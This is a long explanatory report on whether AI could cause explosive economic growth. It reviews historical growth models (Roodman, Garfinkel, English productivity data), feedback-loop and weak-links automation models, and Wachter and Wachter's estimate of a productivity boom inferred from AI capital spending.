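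The evidence for acceleration before 1500 is especially fragile. In Roodman's series, growth in world output doubles from about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE to 0.08% a year between 1 CE and 1500. But a standard database gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for population in 1 CE. If output that year was 75% higher than the estimate, growth was about 0.045% a year in both periods.

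Roodman checked whether errors in the old data affect his results. Cutting the earliest figures by almost two-thirds, with smaller cuts for later ones, moves the median explosion date from 2047 to 2050, and nearly tripling them moves it to 2043. The forecast therefore seems robust to errors that all go in the same direction. The check is less informative about errors that differ from one date to the next, which matter more for whether growth was speeding up before industrialization.

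Garfinkel concludes that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. He thinks the best-grounded ancient datasets are weakly in tension with Kremer's claim. When he fitted the equation to population estimates up to 1700, the range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, which also allows for exponential growth. He also doubts the theory, because his reading on the history of farming suggests that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

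Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use, but draws a different conclusion. They showed growth that was faster than before, which supported continuous acceleration, but slower than the curve required, which counted against it. Without them, we mostly rely on our prior beliefs. Christiano thinks these should favour the smooth view, partly because the idea of two sharp revolutions comes from the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects. Garfinkel gives more weight to the differences between foraging, farming and industrial economies, such as their sources of energy and their ability to accumulate capital. This part of the dispute is about how far to trust a simple model over historians' accounts, so better statistics would not settle it.

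Roodman replied in the discussion below the post. He first objected that Garfinkel mainly tests whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above zero. An exponent of 0.55 also leads to infinity in finite time, only more slowly. Garfinkel agreed, which narrows his critique, though his range for B in the data before 1700 includes zero.

Roodman's second objection, which he also made to Hanson's work, was the lack of a statistical model of the errors. With such a model, a researcher can tell from the errors that a curve is wrong, as Roodman did with his own.

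He also concedes that growth quite plausibly accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are behind us. In Garfinkel's document, he most liked the radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. But he knows of no simple theory that predicts such episodes from the state of the economy, and he points out that seeing history as a series of episodes need not make another acceleration unlikely. Karnofsky takes a similar middle position in *A note on historical economic growth*, calling the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

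### When English growth began

England has far better records than the ancient world, and newer research uses them to date the start of modern growth. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity from 1250 to 1870. Productivity here means how much an economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and capital. They had no reliable output figures for most of the period, so they worked from wages and population:

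log wage = constant − α × log population + log productivity

With a fixed amount of land, more workers means less land for each and lower wages, and α measures the strength of this effect. The Black Death and later plagues were a natural test because they halved the population by 1450 for reasons unrelated to productivity. Wages rose as people died and fell again as the population recovered. By 1630, both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity could hardly have changed. After that, wages and population rose together, which is possible in the equation only if productivity was rising.

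In the 2024 revision of the paper, productivity growth is zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. That is only about 0.2% a year in the first period of growth and 0.5% in the second. Growth therefore began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which many accounts credit with making industrialisation possible.

Productivity growth rose at both dates and stayed higher, as it would in a regime change, but the increases were small and the level of productivity did not leap. The averages can't show how quickly each change happened. Estimates of the second change's size and date have differed between versions of the paper. The 2021 abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave growth of 4% a decade until 1810 and then a "rapid acceleration". In a 2023 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues had growth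 rising from 3% to 6% a decade around 1770. The version they published in 2025 keeps 1600 as the starting point, which has been the most stable finding.

The size of the productivity break that Bouscasse and colleagues find around 1810 depends heavily on how they treat land. Before steam power, energy came mostly from land, as food for workers, fodder for horses and wood for fires. Coal reduced that dependence. They find a much larger break when they ignore this change, which in their estimates explains much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution.

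A smaller break supports the smooth view, since the pace of innovation rose less abruptly than older estimates implied. But an economy that no longer needs more land to grow works differently from one that does, which looks like a change of regime that someone looking only at productivity could miss.

The 340 years of zero growth do not rule out continuous acceleration. It should have produced some growth even then, but Kremer's world population data imply growth so slow in those centuries that it lies within the study's margin of error. Other estimates for England disagree by much more than that. The economic historian Gregory Clark's series shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. If experts can differ this much about one of the best-documented economies in history,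 world output figures for the same centuries cannot show whether growth changed within a decade or over several generations.

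## How AI could change the growth rate, and how suddenly

More output once supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a society can turn extra output into computers even if families don't have more children. In many growth models, the growth rate keeps rising if the feedback is stronger than a certain threshold, and growth fades or settles at a steady rate if it is weaker.

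People who expect a jump from AI claim both that AI will push the economy across this threshold and that measured growth will then rise within about a decade. These claims are separate because an economy could cross the threshold and still take most of a lifetime to speed up noticeably, or grow very fast for several years without crossing it.

### The loop between capital and ideas

Better ideas raise output, and part of that output goes into new machines. If machines can do research, more machines then produce more ideas. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents the condition under which this loop runs away. (ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote the proof. Jones had asked for a cleaner one after the economist Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in an earlier version.)

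With slightly simplified notation, the model has one equation for the stock of capital, K, and one for the stock of ideas, A:

dK/dt = s × A^m × K^α − δK

dA/dt = c × K^β × A^φ

Output is proportional to A^m × K^α. The constants s and c reflect the saving rate and a fixed number of human workers and researchers, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The exponent α is the share of production tasks that machines do, and β is their share of research tasks. The exponent m measures how strongly ideas raise output. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, and a negative value means each discovery makes the next one harder.

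To find the threshold, divide each equation by its own stock to get a growth rate. Capital grows at s × A^m / K^(1−α) − δ, which stays constant only if A^m and K^(1−α) grow equally fast. A 1% rise in ideas therefore supports a rise in capital of m/(1−α) percent. In the same way, ideas grow at c × K^β / A^(1−φ), so a 1% rise in capital supports a rise in ideas of β/(1−φ) percent. One full trip around the loop multiplies the original gain by

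γ = m/(1−α) × β/(1−φ)

If γ is below 1, the gain shrinks on every trip and growth fades, because the number of people is fixed. If γ is exactly 1, growth can stay steady. If γ is above 1, the gain grows on every trip.

It takes one more step to show that output then becomes infinite by a definite date. Let k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ), and ignore depreciation for the moment. The two equations become

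dk/dt ∝ a^n and da/dt ∝ k^p, with n = m/(1−φ) and p = β/(1−α)

Dividing the first by the second and integrating shows that k^(p+1) becomes proportional to a^(n+1) as both grow. Substituting this into the equation for a gives

da/dt ∝ a^(p(n+1)/(p+1))

The exponent is above 1 exactly when γ = p × n is above 1. This is the same type of equation that produced infinite output in Roodman's model of world history. Depreciation doesn't change the threshold, because it removes a fixed percentage of capital each year while the feedback adds a rising percentage.

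Automation raises α and β. Capital's share of income, now around 40%, is a rough guide to α today, but using the same figure for β, the equivalent share in research, is only an assumption. Of the other two parameters, m is assumed to be 1, and φ comes from an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020), cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, which implies that 1/(1−φ) is about 0.32 in the United States.

| Production tasks done by machines (α) | Research tasks done by machines (β) | Strength of the loop (γ) |
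|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.21 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.53 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.75 |
| 70% | 100% | 1.07 |
| 90% | 40% | 1.28 |

With these numbers, automating 90% of production is enough, even if machines do no more research than today, but fully automating research is not. Trammell and Korinek's literature review similarly finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this rise, but might not cause it alone.

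Land and minerals could still prevent explosive growth, since investment can't produce more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that full automation would lead to explosive growth if such fixed inputs had a weight of less than 32% in production.

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a simpler route to 30% growth that needs no new ideas. If AI systems can do everything human workers do, investment can enlarge the workforce directly. With typical US figures, growth then exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% would be enough. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, so it is very uncertain. Growth in this model settles at a high, constant rate, so an AI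 regime need not involve output heading towards infinity in finite time.

### When machines do the research

AI companies already use AI to speed up AI research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask whether this could set off explosive growth even if AI automates little of the rest of the economy. Their model has several research sectors, and progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

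A made-up example with two sectors shows why the links between them matter. Suppose a 1% advance in software supports a further 0.8% in software and 0.4% in hardware, while a 1% advance in hardware supports a further 0.5% in hardware and 0.4% in software. Without the links between sectors, progress in each would die out. But if software advances by 1% and hardware by 0.7%, together they support a further 1.08% in software and 0.75% in hardware. Both gains are larger than the advances that produced them, so the two sectors together are above the threshold.

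Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite values, within six years. In the table above, automating all research left the economy well below the threshold. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the table uses one average figure for how quickly ideas get harder to find, while the network includes fields such as software that may behave quite differently from the average.

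Feedback is especially direct in software. If AI does the research, doubling its efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up if the larger workforce more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the remaining problems. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He thinks it may still be a useful lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

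Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year. In their model, the result depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further software research and how far software is from its physical limits. They forecast AI progress rather than GDP, though, and this progress would raise output only as fast as people put the new systems to work.

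Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation reaches new tasks quickly enough, but their critics mostly doubt that automation will spread that quickly.

### Making half of all tasks free

The two-equation model assumes that doing more of one task can make up fairly well for doing less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ equals 1, as in that model, unlimited progress on a single task makes output unlimited. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so progress on one task alone can't raise output without limit.

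Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that σ is 0.3 and call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". For a small example, suppose an economy consists of two kinds of task, x and y, that account for half of all costs each:

Y = (½ × x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then raises x, while y stays the same.

| Increase in x | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 |
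|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 10-fold | 3.16 | 1.82 | 1.34 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 1.98 | 1.35 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | 1.35 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, a tenfold productivity improvement in half of the economy raises output almost as much as an infinite one. Improving tasks that account for a share v of costs can raise output by at most a factor of (1/(1−v))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the limit is about 19%, which matches Jones's illustrative figure for replacing all cognitive labor.

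The formula leaves out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. If they all moved to the other half of the tasks and were equally good at them, output in the example would be twice as high, at 2.7 times its starting level with σ at 0.3 and 4 times with σ at 0.5. The gain would still be limited, but its size depends about as much on how easily people can change jobs as on the elasticity.

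Reasonable evidence suggests that σ is below 1. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper bound for σ. Computers' share of US business income has also fallen, from 4.3% at the height of the dot-com boom to 3.0% now, even though computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if more computing is worth little without more of everything else.

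A 35% gain happens only once, so growth rises permanently only if machines keep taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks were automated each year, an input they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum amount by which machines' yearly productivity growth exceeds people's drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. This uncertainty affects any forecast based on ChatGPT's estimates, but not the weak-links argument.

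Jones argues elsewhere that growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Simulations by another group suggest that far less automation would be enough.

### Why 30% automation could bring 20% growth

The research group Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model to combine standard economics with estimates of AI costs and progress. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes the model's default simulations, in which world growth can exceed 20% a year when AI is able to do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to be able to do about 50% to 70% of tasks. These shares include all the tasks AI could do, whether or not it is actually doing them.

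GATE includes bottlenecks, but its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, twice the figure that Jones and Tonetti use. If AI made 30% of tasks free and the displaced workers moved to the rest, output would rise about 2.5-fold with GATE's elasticity and 1.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would average 20% or 11% a year if this happened over five years, and 3% or 1.7% if it happened over 30. In this simplified case, the speed of automation affects growth more than the elasticity does.

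The calculation also has no threshold. Output rises by a limited amount and then stops rising, so a few years of 20% growth at 30% automation could be a temporary surge. In GATE, a threshold matters more later, when AI can do nearly everything and investment can keep adding to the workforce.

Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three assumptions, when AI could do 40% of tasks, growth was still 12%, about as high as East Asia's peak rates in the twentieth century. Growth became explosive at around full automation.

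The default simulations are a poor guide to timing. They predicted 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. They also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. The extra frictions lowered AI investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. The model probably leaves out important obstacles, although investors may instead have been far too cautious. Potlogea and Ho list robotics, the slow spread of technology and market power among the omissions. They note that the model also omits factors that would speed up growth, such as general technological progress and AI that rapidly improves its own software.

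They conclude that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth will or won't happen. Their simulations support this well enough. The simulations show that standard bottlenecks don't necessarily prevent very fast growth before all tasks are automated, but not how quickly AI will become able to do those tasks or how soon firms will use it.

### How long each round of feedback takes

The equations so far treat feedback as continuous, with each new machine immediately helping to build the next. In practice, people or machines have to finish designing and building something before it can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

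A quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many doublings fit in before then. He illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

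If every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are. The total can also stay finite when rounds keep getting shorter with no minimum. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their combined length grows without limit, so only a finite number finish by any given date.

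Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, even in a continuous equation. If dA/dt equals A × ln A, the growth rate keeps rising, but A remains finite at every future date. Another of Ord's examples is growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Economic models that use only powers of A cannot produce such paths, because in those models all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity.

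He thinks generation times will probably fall for a while and then reach a floor. If each round also adds a constant percentage, growth then becomes exponential again at a higher rate. His argument is about AI capabilities, but the same arithmetic applies to output. If each round of investment raises output by 10%, growth is 1.9% a year when a round takes five years and 21% when it takes six months. Shortening the rounds would move the economy from one steady growth rate to another, which is a regime change without a singularity. The change would be sudden if the rounds shortened within a few years.

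Ord's examples of improvement loops in AI take seconds (changes to the software around a model), months (better training methods) or decades (a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology). A fast loop can soon run out of things to improve, while whatever depends on slower loops stays the same. This is likely to be an even bigger problem for GDP, which also depends on power stations, factories and houses.

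### Adoption, construction and regulation

Rinehart argues that explosive growth requires adoption without friction. Tractors, like electricity, spread slowly. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt began using them in the 1920s, but wide adoption in the Corn Belt took another 20 years. Rinehart would consider even a doubling of productivity groundbreaking. A doubling over ten years would raise growth by about 7 percentage points a year, which would be easy to notice. Over 50 years it would add only 1.4 points a year, about the difference in growth between a good decade and a mediocre one.

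Construction delays have a different effect because they slow every round of investment. Erdil and Besiroglu find that even substantial delays would reduce growth only slightly in their model. A simple calculation suggests a somewhat larger effect. Suppose an economy that reinvests in AI workers and machines would grow at 30% a year if every investment started producing immediately. An average delay of two years would lower growth to about 21%, and a five-year average would lower it to about 16%. The same five-year delay would lower 2% growth only to 1.8%, so delays would matter much more in a fast-growing economy than they do today. Still, 16% growth would be an extraordinary change, so Rinehart is wrong that very fast growth requires no friction.

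It is less clear how much AI would shorten the delays themselves. AI that could do any job could help firms redesign production and retrain staff, and founders could design new firms around it. But it can't make concrete set much faster, and a planning authority may still require a public hearing.

Governments could also deliberately slow AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation might prevent explosive growth but would probably require lasting coordination between countries and control over many separate developers, which will become harder as training gets cheaper. They see about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against putting much confidence in that number.

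Less ambitious rules could matter too. If the law requires a human doctor to sign every prescription or a human inspector to approve every building, those tasks remain weak links even if AI could do them better. Such rules don't need a global agreement, and many already exist. A country that dropped them might grow faster and pressure others to follow, but this could take decades.

### A jump, a slow ramp or no visible change

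Jones and Tonetti combine weak links with a feedback loop. In their model, higher output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They calculate the strength of the loop from the data. The threshold is again 1, but they find that crossing it does not guarantee a jump.

In the faster of their two calibrations, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. The loop has a strength of about 2, far above the threshold, yet growth takes two decades to rise from about 4% a year to nearly 10% in 2040. The rise is gradual even though the simulation starts with growth above the actual US rate at the time. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if AI eventually takes over every task. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate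 at which people get better at those tasks.

A jump within ten years requires stronger assumptions. In that time, AI would have to take over nearly all tasks, including physical ones, or the tasks left to people would have to be easy to do without. Factories and power plants would also have to be built quickly, and the law would have to let firms use AI widely. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) comes close to this view. The blog post predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, mostly because it predicts that automation will come sooner.

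In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) suggests several reasons Jones and Tonetti may be too pessimistic. Their model has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines, whereas real firms would direct research at the worst bottlenecks. It also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so AI can't improve itself in a loop of its own. And its parameters come from decades in which AI played little part in science. If AI makes it easier to find and combine existing ideas, φ could rise, which would strengthen the loop. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building models that include them.

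The bottleneck argument is the most persuasive. When some tasks become nearly free, the remaining ones take a growing share of income, so the reward for automating them also rises. But a large reward doesn't ensure that they will be automated quickly. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, and software research alone won't produce a machine that can do either.

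Their other calibration follows the historical pattern of US business as a whole. The loop has a strength of 0.95, just below the threshold, but with population growing at 1% a year, long-run growth is still 19%. (Without population growth, the same formula gives no lasting growth.) The economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is only 2.5% in 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than if growth had never changed. Jones and Tonetti also ran one version in which AI eventually automates every task and growth explodes, and another in which people always do 3% of tasks and growth fades. For the first 75 years, the growth rates in all three versions are practically identical.

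## Models in which AI raises output in jumps

In most of the automation models above, output rises smoothly as machines take over more tasks, so it can change suddenly only if automation is very fast. Some financial economists instead assume that productivity occasionally jumps, and use share prices or company spending to estimate how large and how likely a jump is.

### From rare disasters to rare booms

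These models grew out of work on rare disasters, which explains the high average return on shares as a reward for the risk of collapse and which *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* tests on output records from 40 countries. Tsai and Wachter (2014), in *Rare Booms and Disasters in a Multi-sector Endowment Economy*, added the opposite event. (They published the final version in 2016.) In their model, consumption C follows

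dC/C = (μ + μ₁ + μ₂) dt + σ dB

dμ₂ = −κ μ₂ dt + Z dN

Here μ is the normal growth rate, dB represents the usual small shocks, N counts booms and Z is the size of a boom. The term μ₁ represents disasters in the same way, with a negative Z. A boom immediately raises the growth rate by Z. The extra growth then fades at rate κ, so the boom adds Z/κ to log consumption in total. If a boom raises growth by 10 percentage points and half of the extra growth fades each year, consumption ends up about 16% higher and then grows at its old rate. In this report's terms, a boom is a level jump spread over several years.

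Tsai and Wachter wanted to explain why "growth" stocks, which are expensive relative to the firms' book value, have earned less than cheaper "value" stocks despite being riskier. They explain it as a peso problem in which the rare event is a boom rather than a devaluation. Suppose a stock doubles in a boom that has a 3% chance each year, and its average return is 8%. In years without a boom it returns only 5.2%, so it looks like a poor investment until a boom arrives. Tsai and Wachter set the probability of a boom at just under 3% a year, which implies about a one-in-five chance of going 60 years without one. In such periods, value stocks in their model return 2.7 percentage points a year more than growth stocks, compared with 4.3 points in postwar US data.

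This is indirect evidence for an event that the postwar record does not contain, and we can infer little from it about how large the event would be. The gap hardly changes when Tsai and Wachter make very large booms much more common, because two effects roughly cancel. Larger booms make growth stocks riskier, so investors want a higher average return, but they also accept lower returns while they wait for a boom.

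### A productivity jump inferred from capital spending

Wachter and Wachter apply the idea to AI, with company spending in place of stock returns. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital in 2022, about the same in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts from May 2026 put the total for 2026 at about $755 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s. No firm had given a figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated $1,090 billion from contracts, leases and revenue forecasts.

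They treat this spending as evidence of what the firms believe, a method economists call revealed preference. In their model, the AI sector's output is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

where z is productivity and K is capital. Firms keep buying capital until another dollar of it no longer earns the return that investors require. With this equation, the amount they want is directly proportional to z. If desired capital triples while the required return and the depreciation rate stay the same, productivity must have tripled.

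Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year. Spending of $155 billion would therefore just maintain a stock worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Now suppose productivity is multiplied by m shortly before 2024. In the first year, firms replace the worn-out quarter of the old stock and buy an extra 620 × (m − 1). In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the new, larger stock. Total spending from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars, is

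620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m) = 2,452

and solving for m gives

m = (2452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

The firms would therefore lose money on the investment unless productivity in the AI sector jumped by a factor of about 2.7.

The figure is moderately sensitive to its inputs. The 2027 estimate accounts for 44% of the total, and if spending that year only matched 2026, m would be 2.4. About a third of the cost of a data-centre campus goes on buildings and power supply, which last much longer than chips, and allowing for this lowers m to 2.22. Other corrections raise m, because the five firms are only part of the industry and most of the spending comes late in the period, so much of the new capital will have had little time to wear out by the end of 2027. In slides presenting the paper, Wachter and Wachter calculate that m is between 3.4 and 5.0 if the catch-up comes at the end instead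 of the start.

They assume that in each future year productivity either stays the same or is again multiplied by 2.69. The probability of another boom, p, is close to zero until 2028. It is then 50% for two years, so that booms can arrive in 2029 and 2030, and about 4% after that.

The 4% comes from share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 index of large US companies were 1.06% of the share price. If investors require a return of about 8% after inflation, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year to supply the rest. A boom raises productivity by 169%, so booms add 1.69 × p to average growth, which equals 7% when p is about 4%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that an index that includes banks and supermarkets grows like the AI sector, and it ignores share buybacks, which also return cash to investors. If buybacks raised the yield to 3%, p would be 3%.

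### From a leap in one sector to a rise in GDP

The two years at 50% work like two coin flips, which give three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI share of output afterwards | Total GDP gain from AI | Gain per year, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | 8.3% |

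(The paper's introduction gives about 40% for the last scenario, but its abstract, results and conclusion give 58%.) These gains come on top of ordinary growth. Wachter and Wachter get the yearly figures by dividing the total gain by seven. With compounding, 58.2% over seven years is 6.8% a year.

A nearly threefold jump in productivity adds little to GDP in the moderate scenario because the AI sector starts at only 3.1% of output. Raising that 3.1% by 169% raises GDP by about 5%. Firms still have their old equipment when productivity jumps, so the sector's output rises at first by only 93% (a factor of 2.69^(2/3)). The rest of the gain follows as firms add capital. Wachter and Wachter assume that from 2029 firms close a third of the remaining gap each year.

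Later booms matter much more because the AI sector is larger by then. The table applies the same arithmetic to each successive boom, assuming that capital catches up between booms.

| AI share of output before the boom | Immediate GDP gain | GDP gain once capital catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 8.0% | 7.5% | 13.5% |
| 19.0% | 18% | 32% |
| 38.7% | 36% | 65% |

The average for the singularity scenario therefore hides a very uneven path. Under the paper's rules, GDP would rise by roughly 20% in 2030, when the third boom arrives, and by well under 10% in the years on either side. Even the 2030 rate would fall short of the 30% that defines explosive growth. Growth would pass 30% in a fourth boom, but only for a year.

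Some technology executives expect more than this. Elon Musk has predicted that the economy will double in five or six years, which means growth of 12% to 15% a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter calculate that if this means 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, the AI sector would have to grow about 22-fold from its size at the end of 2027. This would take three further booms, one more than in their highest scenario.

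### Rare paths and the average

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the chance of a boom after 2030 is 4% a year. They simulate 10,000 paths to 2050, and no boom occurs in 44% of them. The table gives the odds for an economy that starts from the moderate scenario.

| Booms from 2030 to 2050 | Share of paths | GDP gain from AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 20% |
| 2 | 15% | 58% |
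| 3 | 4% | 160% |
| 4 or more | under 1% | 440% or more |

The most common result is that nothing more happens, and the median gain is 20%. The average gain is nearly 30%. Fewer than one in twenty paths have three or more booms, but those paths account for over a third of the average. For paths that start from the singularity scenario, the average gain by 2050 is 231%, and the middle 80% of them gain between 58% and 440%.

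The same skew affects the paper's headline forecast of about 7% growth a year in the long run. This is the average growth of the AI sector (a 4% chance each year of a 169% rise, or 6.8%), and the whole economy approaches it only as AI becomes nearly all of output. Even then, most histories would fall short of the average. A 169% rise adds 0.99 to log productivity, so with a 4% chance of one each year, almost every history would grow at about 4.0% a year over a very long period. The other 2.8 points come from the few histories in which booms arrive unusually often.

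With p fixed at 4%, these booms are repeated level jumps within one regime, as in a jump-diffusion. A shift in p itself would be a regime change. A lasting rise from near zero to 4% would raise the AI sector's average growth from near zero to 6.8% a year. The effect on GDP would build slowly, because the 4% chance of a boom adds only about half a percentage point to average yearly growth while AI makes up 8% of output, and more as the sector expands.

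Wachter and Wachter assume this shift and fix its date in advance. They justify it partly by learning, since people who have just seen one boom should think another more likely. Learning is a good reason for beliefs to change, but if the true probability was 4% all along and investors have only now noticed, the growth process itself has not changed.

### Managers' beliefs, bubbles and races

The paper describes a productivity boom that is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data". This is hard to reconcile with its equations, in which a productivity jump before 2024 would have immediately raised the sector's output by 93% and added nearly 3% to GDP. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter explain the delay by the time it takes to build capital, but in the model that delays less than half of the gain. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) suggests another explanation, the "productivity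 J-curve". Early spending on intangible assets that complement a new technology can lower measured productivity before the gains appear, but wasted spending would look much the same at first.

Wachter and Wachter accept that their method reveals only what managers believe, and that managers may be wrong. In the late 1990s, for example, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers then needed. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* argues that whether there was a bubble depends on whether future cash flows justify the price of the capital, not on whether the technology survives. The internet survived, but many internet stocks of the 1990s never earned enough to justify their prices.

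Jessica Wachter answered some of these doubts in an interview with the editor Teddy Downey, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026). She agreed that the paper assumes rational investment, but thinks the largest US companies have allocated capital fairly well over the past 20 years. She added that the fibre is now in use, and that investing too little is also a mistake. Downey replied that these companies grew largely by buying competitors, and cited Meta's metaverse as an in-house project that failed. A listener said that if the firms expect the government to rescue them, they might invest this much even for a smaller boom. Wachter said that the model leaves this out.

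The paper cites the American railway boom in its defence. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Companies later abandoned 63% of it, but mostly decades afterwards, once cars and highways had taken the traffic. Output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, so overbuilding can accompany real gains. But AI chips last only about four years on the paper's assumptions, so a firm that builds too early can't wait 20 years for demand.

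Firms may also overinvest because they are racing. If the winner will take most of the market, each may spend as if it expects to win, even though they can't all be right. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity factor is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Every firm is therefore betting on a large gain, but the bets may not be consistent with one another. Wachter and Wachter concede that if some firms fail, there will be less capital and a smaller rise in GDP.

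They also list reasons why spending could understate the gain. Cautious managers may invest too little, and firms that hope to keep monopoly power may hold back capacity. The model also has no spillovers, so cheaper AI never makes the rest of the economy more productive. Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the GDP estimates are too low for this reason.

But the model adds AI output to other output at fixed prices, no matter how much AI there is. If the two are poor substitutes, as in the weak-links models, AI services would become cheap as they became abundant. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, even unlimited progress in 3.1% of the economy would raise GDP by only about 1.4%, a quarter of the gain in the moderate scenario. The firms would then also earn less than they had hoped, so their spending suggests that they don't expect such a bottleneck, though they could be wrong.

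### A jump or a smooth rise?

Even if managers are right about AI, their spending doesn't show that productivity has jumped, because they may be building for a jump they expect. Wachter and Wachter assume that spending through 2027 responds only to the first boom, and that nobody foresees the 50% window until 2028. They call this "admittedly unrealistic" and say that relaxing it would make the estimated boom somewhat smaller.

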